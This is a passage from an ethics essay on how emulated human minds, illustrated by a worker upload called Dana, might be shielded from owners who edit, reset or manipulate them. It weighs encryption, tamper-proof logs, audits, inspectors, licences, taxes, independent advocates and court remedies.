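| Thirteenth Amendment | Slavery and involuntary servitude, including by private owners | Only if courts accept an upload as human |
| EU Charter, Article 3 | Violating mental integrity, chiefly by public bodies | Only if "everyone" includes uploads |
| Psychological continuity (proposed) | Altering someone's identity through her brain without consent, even harmlessly | Only if lawmakers adopt it and extend it to emulated brains |
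| Chile's constitution, 2021 | Using technology on people without respect for their integrity; misusing brain data | It protects the scan subject's data; the upload's own position is unclear |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Nothing directly; it asks governments to require consent and limit monitoring at work | Not as written |

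## How could protections work on a computer someone else controls?

A law against editing uploads would be hard to enforce, because the victim, the evidence and any means of complaining would all be on the owner's computer. Dana's owner could edit her while she was paused, and she would start work the next morning with no visible sign of the change. Sandberg warned that anybody else with access to the computer could do the same. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare someone who runs a simulated world to a god, since that person could adjust the inhabitants' minds, work apparent miracles and undo the past by restoring a saved state. They think anyone with such powers would also have a god's obligations, but some owners would ignore those obligations.

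### Balthasar and the genie

An upload would be less vulnerable if she had a choice of hosts. On Chomanski's graded definition, she would also be less vulnerable if what her owner can withhold mattered less to her, or if the owner were less free to withhold it. If Dana had a year of computer time paid for elsewhere, her owner could take away her job without ending her life. If the owner needed a judge's permission to switch her off, she would still depend on the owner, but the owner couldn't switch her off on a whim.

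Chomanski tells two stories to work out when it is acceptable to make someone this vulnerable. In both, a man called Balthasar lives in a world with many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant the device described earlier, which can rewrite the child's personality or kill the child. Only Balthasar will control it. If he refuses, the embryo loses its chance of a life.

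In the first story, everyone always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it, because nobody will misuse the device. In the second story, people are selfish and often enjoy causing pain, so making the offer and accepting it would both be wrong. Inspectors and courts would not help, because the people running them would be just as cruel.

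Real people fall between these extremes, and Chomanski assumes that most of them are mainly self-interested. Protections should therefore make it in people's own interest to treat uploads well, and must work even if the protectors are no better than the owners.

Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit would object even to the first story, because they think a person is unfree if somebody has arbitrary power over her, whether or not that power is ever used. By that standard, the child and Dana would both be unfree, however kind Balthasar and Dana's owner were. Balthasar can at least reply that the child would otherwise have had no life, but Dana's owner can't make that defense, because the owner could release her file.

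### Locks on the machine

Sandberg suggests giving emulated people strict privacy, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their physical body. If Dana owned her computer, anyone who opened it without permission would be trespassing on her property. She would first need the right to own things, or a friend who could hold the computer in trust for her. But someone who controls the building could still cut the power, and owning one computer would not protect copies of her file on other computers.

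Sandberg also mentions encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to run it, and the owner could then read and change it. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on data while it stays encrypted. Dana's owner could use them to run her without being able to read her mind. With further checks that nobody has altered the data between steps, a blind attempt to edit her would only make the file unusable.

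Encryption may cost too much for most workers. Current methods can make a program run thousands of times slower, and even a large improvement might not be enough. In the earlier example, Dana's work earns $50,000 a year and she costs $48,000 a year to run. If encryption doubled that cost, her owner would lose $46,000 a year.

Encryption would also leave the owner able to delete Dana, or to save her encrypted file and restart it from the same point five hundred times, trying a different speech on her each time. A tamper-resistant chip could prevent these restarts. It would stamp each message to Dana with the next number in a sequence, and her software would ignore any message with the wrong number. An old copy would accept only a number that the chip had already used, so nobody could restart it. But this would also block legitimate backups, so if a fire destroyed her computer, her friends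 might have a perfect copy of her that they could not run.

These protections have to be in place before anyone else gets a readable copy of the file. A company that scans Dana's brain could keep such a copy and encrypt only the one it shows to inspectors. Chomanski's general objection is that ordinary people would have to set up and enforce these protections too, and they might abuse their position just as owners might. Encryption could even help a bad owner by preventing inspectors from seeing what the owner is doing to the people on the server.

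### What hackers could do

Dana also needs protection from strangers. Bostrom and Shulman observe that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. They add that an attacker who hacks or replaces a country's digital workers but leaves the hardware intact can take over the country's production. Attacks on digital populations may therefore be more tempting than attacks on human ones, since a conqueror who massacres a human population loses much of what it could have produced.

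Copying an uploaded worker makes the danger worse, because ten thousand copies running on the same software share every flaw in it. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes a similar danger for people with brain implants. If millions used the same system, one breach could let attackers manipulate their neural data or impair their thinking all at once.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the wider risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Easy theft would be bad for uploads too, because a thief with Dana's file could also steal the computing time to run it.

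Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour publishing emulation software. They think openness would make emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. Open software would let outsiders look for hidden tools for editing Dana, but it would also give a thief the software needed to run a stolen copy of her.

### Inspectors and licences

Bostrom and Shulman think societies will need to monitor private computers that can hold digital minds, perhaps through something like the services that protect children from abuse. An owner might object that an inspector would see trade secrets, and Dana might not want a stranger reading her thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest making the inspector a digital mind too. It would have full access to the computer, report whether any crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source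 code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked.

This would protect privacy well, but an inspector that remembered nothing couldn't answer questions about what it had seen if the owner disputed its report. The inspector would also depend on the owner's hardware during the visit, so the owner might show it a staged server on which everyone was unedited. If the inspector were an upload, wiping its memory would be a reset, which it would have to agree to freely. Most seriously, an inspector that met the edited Dana would find a contented woman doing her job, and nothing about her present state would show that she used to want to leave.

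Chomanski doubts that agencies modelled on child protection would achieve much. Several studies have found that mandatory reporting and investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. The effect is hard to study because the agencies mostly investigate families already in trouble, but these findings give little reason for confidence. Owners would also be harder to restrain than parents, who usually love their children.

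Governments could instead require a licence to create or run uploads. Hugh LaFollette has proposed licences for parents, and Christopher Freiman objects that politics would shape the standards more than evidence about good parenting would. Chomanski expects the same problem with uploads, particularly if a licence were worth a lot of money. Owners would lobby the licensing body, and the uploads might have no vote. A complete ban would avoid this problem but could create a black market run by unscrupulous people.

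The philosopher John Basl points out that research on artificial consciousness lacks the oversight that protects human and animal subjects. Universities provide that oversight through review boards, but Chomanski finds little solid evidence that the boards protect people. Some scholars are very critical of them, while others say that nobody has workable criteria for judging them. Without good measurements, we can't conclude that review boards fail, but we have reason to test them before relying on them.

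American animal law is a more worrying precedent. The Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals, as well as rats and mice, the animals researchers use most. If legislators wrote a similar law for uploads, the industries that ran the most uploads would have the strongest reason to seek an exemption. Voters could object, but most know little about even basic policy, and few would investigate what happens on a payroll company's servers.

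Bradley and Saad suggest a tax that would rise with how many signs of moral status a system shows and how badly its users would be treating it if it had that status. Dana would score close to the maximum for moral status, so the tax would depend mostly on her treatment. In the earlier example, an edit earned the owner $1,000 a year from each copy, so a tax of $1,500 a year on each edited copy would make the edit unprofitable. Dana would not need to complain, but the tax office would have to find out about the edit.

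### Protection for sale

Chomanski prefers competing protectors to a single one. Uploads who earn money would pay for protection, so companies would compete to provide it. Each company would also watch how its rivals treated their clients, because a neglected upload could become a customer. These companies might search for secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. Uploads might also choose their citizenship, and governments would compete to offer good conditions in return for taxes.

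The main advantage of this proposal is that it doesn't depend on anyone being unusually kind. A protector who did a bad job would lose business, as a careless bank does. The proposal would suit a free upload who earns her own money and can move her file.

Dana can't move because her owner keeps her earnings and decides where she runs. Chomanski notes that if uploading preserves personal identity, people could sign up with a protection agency before their scans. Dana could have done this at 40, when she had savings and a lawyer. But the agency could only watch unless it had a legal right to enter the owner's server and to move her if it found a problem.

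Competition also keeps companies in check only while their customers can become dissatisfied. A protection agency needs deep access to its clients' files, so it could make them slightly more loyal, and they would then stay and review it well. Choosing a government has a related weakness, which Chomanski acknowledges. Governments that want to attract the industry might compete to define abuse as narrowly as possible, and an owned upload would live under whichever law her owner preferred.

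### When the worker no longer complains

Many of these safeguards rely on the worker to notice that something is wrong and respond, but a compliance edit can take away her reason to do so. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists rights that its author proposed for emulations in 2010, including full access to one's own source code and a right not to have anyone manipulate it against one's will. After the edit, Dana could have both rights and not want to use either. The article also quotes Sandberg's warning that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes. The edited Dana can express her wishes, but her owner has chosen them.

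| Safeguard | Who has to act | After Dana's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints line, right to sue, right to quit | Dana | Fails if she no longer objects |
| Competing protection agencies | Dana, or a rival that wants her business | Fails unless the rival may investigate without her asking |
| Inspection | The inspector | Can reveal bad conditions, but needs a record of the earlier Dana to reveal the edit |
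| Tax on mistreatment | The tax office | Works if the office can detect the edit |
| Lawsuit by an outsider | The outsider | Works if the outsider can get evidence |

A regulator who relied on complaints could reward the worst owners. Suppose ten thousand unedited copies of Dana make 300 complaints a year, and ten thousand edited copies make two. If the regulator sent inspectors where complaints were most common, they would visit the owner who had not edited the workers.

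An unedited worker's complaint might not get out either. Her owner could pause her while she was writing it, restart her from a copy saved that morning and give her an easier day. She would not remember having anything to complain about. To be useful, a complaints line would have to reach someone outside through a channel the owner could not block, and that person would have to investigate if messages suddenly stopped.

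The law could require both Dana's consent and an independent body's approval before any edit. This would let her object before the edit was made. The computer could enforce the rule by blocking changes to her file unless both had entered a key.

If the owner's engineers wrote the software that checks the keys, they could hide a way around it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss the same problem for programs that enforce treaties between countries that distrust each other. They suggest that the less expert side could design the program and the more expert side inspect it, since the less expert side would be less likely to spot a trap in the other side's design. In this case, Dana's representatives would write the software and the owner's engineers would check it, which works only if her representatives are skilled enough to build it. Approval also covers only edits, so the rules would need to address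 resets, rehearsed persuasion and selection separately.

**Logs the owner cannot change.** A computer can calculate a file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Dana's computer could send the fingerprint of her file to an outside body whenever she stopped and started. If someone edited her while she was paused, the two fingerprints would not match. The outside body would not learn anything about her thoughts, because nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint.

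An edit made while Dana was running would be harder to detect, because her file changes constantly as she thinks and learns. Bostrom and Shulman mention a cheaper alternative to storing every final state of an AI, which is to keep enough information to reconstruct that state exactly, including the starting file, all later inputs and the settings of any random processes. Auditors could use the same kind of records to rerun an hour of Dana's life. If the rerun ended with a different file from the one her owner reported, either someone had interfered or the records were wrong.

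But Bostrom and Shulman also think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. An auditor who reran a miserable hour would make somebody live through it again, so audits should be short and random. Suppose auditors recheck 1% of each copy's hours, and the owner secretly edits each copy once. They would have only a 1% chance of catching an edit to a single copy, but about a 63% chance of catching at least one edit among 100 copies, and over 99% among 500. An owner who edited one file and then copied it would leave fewer edits to find, so auditors should always check the history of any file copied on a large scale. These checks would not reveal a copy the owner ran secretly on another computer.

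**Outside advocates.** Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the largest AI organisations should appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, and that these representatives should become more independent over time. Bradley and Saad think such a representative may be necessary but would fall far short of giving Emma a proper say in how people treat her. The company could not ensure she was well represented after selling her around the world. A representative paid by Dana's owner also has a reason to overlook a profitable edit.

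An advocate should therefore work for somebody else and be able to sue without waiting for Dana to ask. Emulated animals cannot hire a protection agency, so Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf. The outsiders would keep part of the damages, which would give people a financial reason to look for abuse. Although the edited Dana can talk, she is in much the same position as the animals when it comes to getting help. A court in Detroit has already heard a similar case, in which Kaimowitz, rather than the patient, sued over psychosurgery. The patient had signed the consent forms.

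Chomanski notes that outsiders paid for finding abuse would profit if it happened, and suggests that liability insurers might help to keep them in check. The edited Dana might also tell the court that she is happy and wants her advocate to go away. The advocate could reply that the lawsuit concerns what the owner did to Dana's earlier self, so it can go ahead without anyone changing her now. It would help if Dana had named the advocate before the edit.

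Someone other than the owner should keep a copy of the woman saved before the edit. Without it, the court could not compare her before and after, and the owner could claim that she had simply grown more patient. The copy is also a person whom a thief could run, so the custodian should encrypt it and divide the key among, say, five people, any three of whom could unlock it together.

### Is restoring the original a remedy or a second wrong?

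Suppose an advocate wins Dana's case six years after the edit, and the custodian still has the original file. The court could order the owner to replace the edited Dana with the saved one, which would put everything back as it was before the edit.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that if other copies of an emulated brain exist, deleting one seems "at worst like property damage", since someone can always restore it from backup. That is most plausible when the backup is a few seconds old. The edited Dana has lived for six years since her backup was saved. She may have made friends and changed her mind about many things for reasons unrelated to the edit, and the backup contains none of that. She has done nothing wrong, so overwriting her and destroying those years would be a second wrong, in addition to the one her owner committed.

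The court could instead leave the edited Dana alone and run the saved Dana alongside her. Bradley and Saad warn that backups reduce the risk of wrongful destruction only by increasing the risk of wrongful creation. Their example is Emma, whose company would be creating more people for its own use. Waking the saved Dana would be less like creating someone, because she already had a life and wanted to leave her job and continue that life. If she woke free, with money and a choice of hosts, she would get much of what her owner had denied her. She would also find that six years had passed and that another woman had her name and her friends. So before any edit, someone should ask Dana whether she would want to be woken in these circumstances.

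Bradley and Saad also ask when to make backups. For edits, the clear answer is immediately before each one. The right time is harder to identify for slow changes such as repeated persuasion, because no single moment separates the old Dana from the new. The custodian would therefore also need to save her at regular intervals.

The edited Dana should decide what happens to her own mind. Her advocate could show her the court's findings and let her talk to the saved Dana, then offer to reverse the edit while keeping her memories of the past six years. She might refuse because of the edit, but the court should not force another edit on her. She could still receive damages, be free to leave, and accept the offer later.

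Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the states of today's most advanced AI systems so that people can later revive them and give them better lives. They think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running costs on storage. At that rate, storing one copy of Dana would cost $48 a year. They also suggest that societies could restrict a dangerous AI now, keep its saved state and compensate it once that was safe. This makes sense when the restriction is urgent and protects the public. Dana's owner faces no emergency, so a promise to compensate her in thirty years would not excuse editing her today.

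Bradley and Saad's last worry is what eventually happens to backups. A company that promises to keep Dana's file may go bankrupt or lose interest. A fund of $2,400 earning 2% a year above inflation could pay for her storage indefinitely, and the law could require her owner to set it up before any edit. But running her costs a thousand times as much as storing her. If the law required owners to fund only storage, custodians might end up storing thousands of people whom nobody could afford to run.
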